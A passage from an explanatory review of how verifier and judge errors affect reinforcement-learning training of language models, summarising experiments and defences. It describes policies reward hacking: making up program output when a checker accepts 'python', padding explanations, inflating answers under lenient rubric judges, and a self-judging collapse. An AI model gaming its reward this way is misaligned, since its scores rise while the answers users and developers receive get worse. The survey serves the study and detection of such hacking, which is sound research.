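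They then reversed some of the results, from pass to fail or fail to pass. Each of the four patterns reverses a different unit at once, either a single cell, a whole row, a whole column or the entire grid. Every unit has the same chance of being reversed, so all four patterns have equal false positive and false negative rates. The table gives the highest validation scores when that chance is 10%, where 1 would mean passing every test.

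| What changes together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| One result | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| All results of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| The entire grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Errors that affect the whole group appear to do less damage, although many of these figures come from one or two runs. When the entire grid flips, good programs get the negative of their proper advantages and bad ones do too. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

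(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

where A is the list of clean advantages. The direction survives as long as p is below one half. Reversing the results of individual programs scrambles their order within the group, and GRPO's normalization may then distort the signal further.

The paper's main results use the entire-grid pattern with Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 0.890 without noise and stayed within one point of that at every noise level tested up to 20%. It fell to 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The intervals include larger losses; at 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval covers only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems.

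This pattern is also mild, and a real verifier rarely reverses every verdict in a group at once. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so a program that benefited from a mistake once would probably not benefit the next time, whereas a real verifier may make the same mistake every time. They state that their experiments don't model such persistent errors or establish a general level of noise that training can tolerate.

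Their tests with real judges are closer to practice. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test, and these predictions replaced the true results in training. The policy's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Reversing the entire grid of test results 40% of the time did less harm than the smaller judge, with an average peak of 0.817. Each judge had only one training run, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result fits the concern that a judge's mistakes are worse than random ones.

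### Errors that depend on a feature of the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such systematic errors on a task with an exact checker, adding and subtracting decimals, as in "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756". They added a deliberate flaw to the checker used in training and measured true performance with the exact one. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved in one attempt after training.

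| Flaw in the training verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
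| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors and the bracket rule mostly slowed learning. When the verifier accepted near misses or "Certainly", performance levelled off well below that of clean training, and when it accepted "python", the models lost nearly all of their ability to do the task. Runs with different random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model had broadly the same three outcomes.

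The policy learned a different habit with each of the two words. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up its output. Both habits earned full reward, but only the first is compatible with getting the sum right.

Egashira and colleagues predict such outcomes by calculating a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage the exact checker would have given to answers containing the pattern. A positive value means these answers tend to be better than the rest. The researchers measured the conditional advantage of various three-word phrases in the untrained model's answers, then trained a separate model for each phrase, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing it.

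Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. When the conditional advantage was negative, the result depended on how common the phrase was at the start, because a rare phrase can disappear before the policy learns that it earns a high reward. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy learned to repeat the prompt and ended with a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The policy stopped using it and reached a true reward of 0.89.

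The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict these results, because the rate changes as the policy learns. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, and GRPO cannot learn without differences in reward.

A rule with fewer false positives could do more harm. Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss rule to accept errors only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. One explanation is that a two-sided range still centres on the right answer, whereas a one-sided range pushes the policy towards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

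Surprisingly, one verifier with many false negatives only delayed learning. It rejected every answer in English, so at the start it rejected almost all right answers. The false negative rate then fell quickly as the policy adapted. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

The same flaw can also ruin one policy without affecting another. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote the word "python", so the verifier's flaw did not affect it.

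The reward formula helps explain why the policy didn't exploit the flaw, and learned almost as well as in clean training, when the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half of the time. A wrong answer with the word then got an average reward of 0.5, while a right answer always got 1. The best attainable reward therefore depends on the false positive rate for the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts most often, rather than on the average false positive rate. If that rate is below t, right answers still get the highest average reward, although the policy may take a long time to learn this.

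Using the exact checker for one step in ten prevented most of the loss from flaws that had caused a plateau. With "python", the policy still collapsed unless the exact checker was used every second step.

These experiments used one simple task and flaws that the researchers wrote themselves. They show that a low initial error rate does not guarantee safe training, but they do not show how often real verifiers have flaws as easy to learn as a single word.

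### Which errors a fact-checker resembles

None of these experiments trained a policy on a fact-checker's verdicts, so the comparison can only be inferred from how fact-checkers fail. Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker changed some of its verdicts when they reran it on identical input, so some fact-checker mistakes are random. But it changed far fewer verdicts than it got wrong, so most of its mistakes must have recurred.

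Random mistakes also average out in long answers. Suppose a checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 judges 25 claims independently. Random errors then typically shift the text's factual precision score by about 6 points, compared with 30 for a single claim. Errors that all go in the same direction don't average out, so they make up a larger share of the remaining error.

A verifier's recurring mistakes do the most harm when they depend on something the policy controls. In short question answering, the user chooses the subject, so whether the checker faces an obscure one depends mainly on the question. In a biography or an essay, the policy chooses which facts to include and can leave out obscure ones. A fact-checker that rejects true claims for lack of evidence then resembles the verifier that rejected a LaTeX bracket, except that the reader loses information when the policy drops obscure facts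 and loses nothing when it drops the bracket.

False acceptances probably resemble the near-miss rule more than the magic words. Human experts in Wilde and colleagues' study accepted the claim about Iran's missile programme because it only slightly overstated the truth. Such mistakes may also be one-sided. A checker that doesn't distinguish "all" from "most" will accept overstatements, whereas the corresponding understatements are usually true anyway. The arithmetic experiments suggest that a policy could learn to overstate its claims under such a checker, though none of these studies has shown this for prose.

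### Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm

In selection, false positives are worse than false negatives, because making more attempts can make up only for false negatives. For random errors in training, the two have the same effect in the formula, since lowering t by 0.1 (more false negatives) and raising f by 0.1 (more false positives) both reduce t − f by 0.1.

In Egashira and colleagues' random-noise experiments, neither type of error was consistently worse. Rejecting half of the right answers (false negatives) lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, more than twice the drop from accepting half of the wrong ones (false positives). For Qwen, false positives did slightly more harm. The OLMo result may be due to the two errors affecting different stages of training. If a policy is right 10% of the time, a 50% false negative rate makes 5% of all verdicts wrong, while a 50% false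 positive rate makes 45% wrong. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, these figures are reversed. False negatives may therefore limit learning more in the final stage, when the policy gets most answers right.

Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but their design can't separate the effects of the two errors. A false negative set every result in a group to "fail", and a false positive set every result to "pass". Either way, all the programs that received a test score got the same reward, so the group gave the policy no information about which program was better. Swapping the two rates therefore made practically no difference to the training signal.

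Studies with real verifiers have mixed results because they change different things. Cai and colleagues improved results by accounting for a rule-based checker's false negatives, so those errors evidently hurt training. But for three of the four models, replacing that checker with a language-model judge, a kind of verifier known for accepting wrong answers, worsened results by more than the correction had improved them. Llama ended up less accurate than before training. Plesner and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge also trained a poor policy, even though it accepted over 90% of correct results. Neither comparison isolates the effect of false positives, since the judges differed from their alternatives in other ways too.

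False positives and false negatives differ most clearly when they are systematic, because training pushes the policy towards wrong answers the verifier accepts and away from right answers it rejects. The policy can then learn to give a rejected answer in another form, but only if the verifier accepts some form of it. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, the policy gets no useful signal there and training can't improve it. A fact-checker that never finds evidence about a village would have the same effect on true statements about it, however the policy phrased them.

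## How optimization exploits a verifier's mistakes

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rate on ordinary answers, but training changes which answers the verifier has to judge. The policy that maximizes the RLVR objective from the first section gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(v(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model, v(y) is the verifier's score and β is the cost of drifting from that model. Because of the exponential, a modest advantage in score can make a rare kind of answer common.

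Suppose nearly all answers deserve a score of 0.7 and receive it, but one in 1,000 is heavily padded, deserves 0.3 and receives 1. Before optimization, a check of 100 random answers has a 90% chance of finding no padded ones. With a drift penalty weight of β = 0.05, optimization makes padded answers about 400 (e⁶) times more likely relative to the others, so they make up 29% of the optimal policy's answers. With β = 0.03, they make up 96%. Training often stops before it reaches this optimum, but some developers leave out the drift penalty, in which case the optimal policy gives only padded answers.

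The result is reward hacking, in which the score used in training, called the proxy reward, rises without the answers improving. To detect this, researchers score the same answers with a reference reward, a more trusted measure not used in training.

### Rubric rewards

Much of the research on reward hacking outside mathematics and code concerns rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not met. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

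R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

When a criterion describes a fault, a reply gets the points for it if the judge doesn't find that fault. For the earlier question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for not suggesting a wait until morning. A reply that meets the first and last criteria scores 8/10. A rubric can penalize a reply for leaving something out, which a check of the reply's statements can't do.

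Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and science questions. Compared with training on a judge that gives one overall rating, their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would turn a score of 0.30 into 0.39. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may share the blind spots of the training rubrics. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't use rubrics.

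An earlier version of the paper, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), set the weights by hand, from 0.3 for optional criteria to 1.0 for essential ones. It also tested a method that needs no weights, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test because programs can check its final results. Its prompts contain requirements such as a length limit or a forbidden word. One language model turned each prompt into a checklist, another judged each item, and the reward was the share of items met. This training raised the score of Cohere's Command R7B model on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, from 73.89% to 85.00%. Training with the exact programs raised it to 88.92%, so the imperfect checklists and judge still achieved about three quarters of the gain from exact checking.

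The judge was much more reliable on single requirements than on whole responses. When the smaller of two judges assessed whole responses, it accepted 48% of those that met every requirement and 34% of those that didn't. On single requirements, it accepted 87% of those met and 28% of those not met. The difference t − f, which sets the strength of the training signal in the previous section, rose from 0.14 to 0.59. But when requirements are scored separately, a response that meets two of three gets a reward of 2/3, even if the user needs all three.

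Results were much worse when the policy judged its own responses. The IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps while the measured reward rose. The same model wrote and judged the responses, so an update could raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse. When the original policy was a separate judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost the same as before training. Labelled examples for the judge and a penalty for approving failed responses made self-judging workable, but the best score was only 77.02%, after 100 steps.

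### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A policy can also exploit a judge that never changes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored responses to the same test prompts against the same rubrics. The proxy and reference rewards differ only in who applies the criteria, so the rubric can't cause a gap between them.

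The table shows each judge's mistakes on the untrained model's responses as a share of all its verdicts. A mistake is a verdict that disagrees with the panel's majority vote. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the last column shows the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and domain | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | New credits that the panel rejected |
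|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, about one in ten of the weak judge's verdicts in medicine gave credit wrongly. By the end of training, the panel rejected nearly two thirds of what the policy had just gained credit for.

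The two figures have different denominators, and some wrong new credits would appear even without hacking. A judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes reject an unmet criterion at one checkpoint and credit it at the next. The share of wrong credits also rises when real improvement slows, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. The increase from 39% to 65% therefore doesn't measure exploitation alone.

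Other results support the conclusion that the policy was exploiting the judge. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Each configuration had only one training run, but models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

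Comparing the judges with human experts would have done little to predict these results. On a separate set of responses, the strong judge scored a macro F1 of about 80 out of 100 against the experts' labels, and the weak one about 75. The panel members scored 79 to 81, about the same as the strong judge. Some of the panel's rejections under the strong judge may therefore be mistakes, although requiring all three members to agree should reduce them.

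Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause, and found three types in fairly similar numbers:

- The criterion required several things, and the judge gave credit for only some of them (36.0%).
- The judge credited something that the response never stated, such as a claim or a reason (34.6%).
- The judge accepted a related idea, or a response on the same topic, in place of the specific content required (29.4%).

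For example, a criterion might require a reply to recommend an ambulance and explain why driving to hospital is dangerous. A judge makes the first type of mistake if it credits a reply that only recommends the ambulance. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of causes was similar, so a stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

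### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits an important quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's responses before and after medical training that used the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the earlier model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

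This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including specific content. Criteria for inclusion carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for correctness and avoiding faults carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It's easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. The trained policy wrote responses that were 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims. Some factuality rewards similarly encourage claims that are true but irrelevant.

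The prompt without a rubric still included instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims and put a short, accurate response above a longer one with several errors. These instructions partly explain the loss in conciseness. The loss in factual correctness is more worrying, since few users would accept it in exchange for completeness. Only models compared these responses, so the size of the decline depends on their judgement.

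A stronger judge reduced the decline but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

Besides missing criteria, the way criteria are combined into a reward may contribute to the reversal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and tested other ways of combining the criteria without changing their wording. Grouping related criteria, so that a response must meet all of those in a group to earn credit, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. This is compatible with Dash and colleagues' finding that separate items are easier to judge, because their task was to meet a set of explicit requirements, whereas the quality of a medical answer depends on more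 than whether each part is correct.

### A test with a computable true score

The reference rewards in these studies mostly come from language models, which may make the same mistakes as the judge under study. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task whose true score a program can calculate. A set of rules allows or blocks a computer request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model being trained must explain a decision by citing the features responsible.

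There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision. The true score, faithfulness, is mainly the F1 of the features an explanation cites against these sets. It falls if the explanation omits a necessary feature or adds an irrelevant one.

One proxy rewarded explanations only for sufficiency, meaning that they cite enough features to determine the decision. Extra features can't lower this score. An explanation that cites the three features that determine a decision plus five others is fully sufficient, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is only 0.55.

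The model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. After 150 steps, the proxy score was 0.940 on 96 held-out cases, but true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised faithfulness to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each proxy's selection error. They wrote pairs of explanations with different true scores and calculated how often the proxy scored the worse one higher, counting a tie as half an error. A perfect ranking gives 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

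| What the training score rewarded | Selection error | True faithfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for others | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Stating the correct decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The true score's formula, with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

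Rows with two figures cover two training runs. The audit measured the last selection error on a different set of cases, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. Rewarding only the correct decision had the worst error but did less harm than rewarding sufficiency, because almost every answer soon stated the correct decision. All the answers in a group then received the same score, and 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing. The researchers therefore also include u, the share of steps with any difference in reward:

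damage ≈ b · (selection error) · u

Damage is the faithfulness lost compared with training on the true score. In the first set of runs, b was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which overrate answers on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier can reward a wrong behaviour that is easy for the policy to learn. A pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good answers, which wastes some of the training signal.

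The language-model judge did no measurable harm because it ranked explanations almost correctly. It overrated the model's explanations at the start of training, but a constant error cancels out under GRPO. The formula predicts a loss of about 0.06 for this judge, and the actual loss was less than 0.01. The judge's task was also narrow. It identified which features an explanation cited, and a program did the scoring, so padding still lowered the reward. This single run is weak evidence about judges that rate the quality of an essay or the soundness of medical advice.

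The evidence that rewarding sufficiency does damage is much stronger than the evidence for how much. The original average loss of 0.218 did not replicate. On a second implementation, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 across ten comparisons, and was clearly distinguishable from zero in seven. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including the model's numerical precision and the number of trained weights, but none accounted for it. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters.

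In a test on real access policies, the padded model cited nearly every feature. It had the highest F1 of any version because its high recall outweighed its low precision, so someone comparing only F1 scores would have chosen it.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

An audit can show that a judge accepts certain bad responses without showing which ones a policy will learn. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that a policy can learn a flaw only if it sometimes produces the response and the judge rewards it. They multiply the two rates to get the flaw's exposure:

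exposure = (share of responses with the flaw) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

Suppose 2% of responses have flaw A and the judge accepts 60% of them, while 1% have flaw B and the judge accepts 90% of them. With 256 responses per training step, the policy is rewarded about 3.1 times for responses with flaw A and 2.3 times for responses with flaw B, so it should exploit flaw A earlier.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with judges that compared each response with a reference answer. Some judges accepted responses that contained no real answer. The model exploited such a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only six of the 12 runs.

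Here too, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On a hard problem, a GRPO group may contain no correct responses, so a wrongly accepted response can be the only one rewarded. In a group of eight, a response gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one to receive a reward of 1, compared with 0.58 if six responses receive it.

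This experiment's main weakness is that the researchers first taught the model the flaws. In the main runs, flawed responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without such examples, the model produced almost no flawed responses, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. When only about 3% to 4% of the examples were flawed, the exposure score still correctly predicted all six runs. But it can't predict a flaw that the starting policy doesn't yet produce, and a long training run gives such flaws more time to emerge.

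*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a policy find a bias early. The researchers added a bonus to a rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as a certain tone or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It began early when the feature was about as common in good responses as in poor ones, and latest for self-praise, which was initially more common in poor responses. A feature found in good responses can spread as the policy learns to produce them, before it has learned to exploit the bonus, but six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

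### Evidence for the defences

The audits by Lyu and colleagues and by Arunkumar and colleagues are promising because they happen before any damage is done. But both studies had a program that could tell right answers from wrong ones. For factual prose, developers would need people to label the test answers, and the audit would cover only the kinds of bad answer they thought to include.

A stronger judge is the best-supported defence against misapplied criteria. It greatly reduced wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but it is more expensive and doesn't fix an incomplete rubric.

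*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge and makes its rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, the method removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every response in a group, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns credit every time. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on science questions with the full rubric, its score from a stronger judge reached 67.5% and then fell 21.5 points. With half the criteria removed, the score fell 16.4 points. Late in training, scores averaged 7.0 points higher with dropout than without it in science, and 2.0 points higher in medicine.

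The method slows the decline without preventing it, probably because a trick still increases the reward on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random removal changes a response's expected advantage only by a constant factor. It also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. In the science experiment, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a much better model than continuing to the end with dropout.

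To stop at the peak, developers need a signal other than the training score. A held-out panel can provide one affordably if it scores only occasional checkpoints. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they used it every 20 steps. A panel that uses the training rubric detects only misapplied criteria, so it should make some of its comparisons without the rubric.

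Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how probable the same responses would be without it:

Δ = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric)]

The average is per token. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With the weak medical judge and models of three sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping at the peak of the judge's own score would have given one 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, so using Δ had only a small benefit by this measure. Δ also depends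 on the training rubric, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

Developers can also look for hacking in the training logs. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting and searches for the step where it began. The best version's estimates of that step were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs with hacking. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six. But the comparison included no runs without hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

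Developers can also check some answers with a more reliable verifier during training and use the results to correct the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that outside checks are necessary because the training record contains only the original verifier's scores, which don't distinguish correct answers from wrong answers it accepted. The same record is therefore consistent with rising or falling correctness.

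The choice of which answers to check strongly affects how much hacking remains. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), about a quarter of a coding model's attempts were hacks at the start. Checking the groups with the fewest passing attempts first reduced hacking to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order left it between 36% and 52%, even with about twice as many checks. This fits Lyu and colleagues' result, since an accepted hack gets its largest advantage when few other answers pass.

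The penalty for a detected hack also matters. If a hack receives the same reward as an honest failure, then in a group where only hacks passed, every attempt scores the same and the model learns nothing from the group. Hacking disappeared only when a detected hack scored below an honest failure. In these experiments, a stronger automatic check could identify the hacks. In prose, a panel or a person would have to identify them, and mistaking a good answer for a hack would penalize it heavily.

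Another approach is to improve the verifier during the search while testing it against fixed answers. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues do this in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, an evolutionary search that improves both the agents that perform a task and the evaluators that score them. The evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system tests it and several challengers on held-out examples with known answers. A challenger replaces the evaluator only if a cautious estimate of the challenger's accuracy is higher, and the system then erases the old evaluator's scores. In a test that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

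Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the scientific papers written by the resulting system, compared with 21.8% for a search with a fixed evaluator and a similar budget. One of the four reviewers came from the new search itself, but without it the averages are still 42% and 26%. However, the reviewers' acceptance rates for the same system ranged from 2% to 81%, and Iacob and colleagues found that language-model reviewers can favour machine-written papers. The higher average may therefore partly reflect weaknesses that the reviewers share.

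The results for mathematical proofs were less favourable. The new search used about 76% more tokens than the fixed-evaluator search to reach the same average score, 3.73 out of 7. A longer search reached 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by hand, but the hand-designed system got more proofs fully correct. Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short runs. They also acknowledge that the fixed examples limit what the evaluator can learn to measure. If the examples test only whether claims are accurate, an evaluator could pass every test and still reward answers that leave out information the reader needs.
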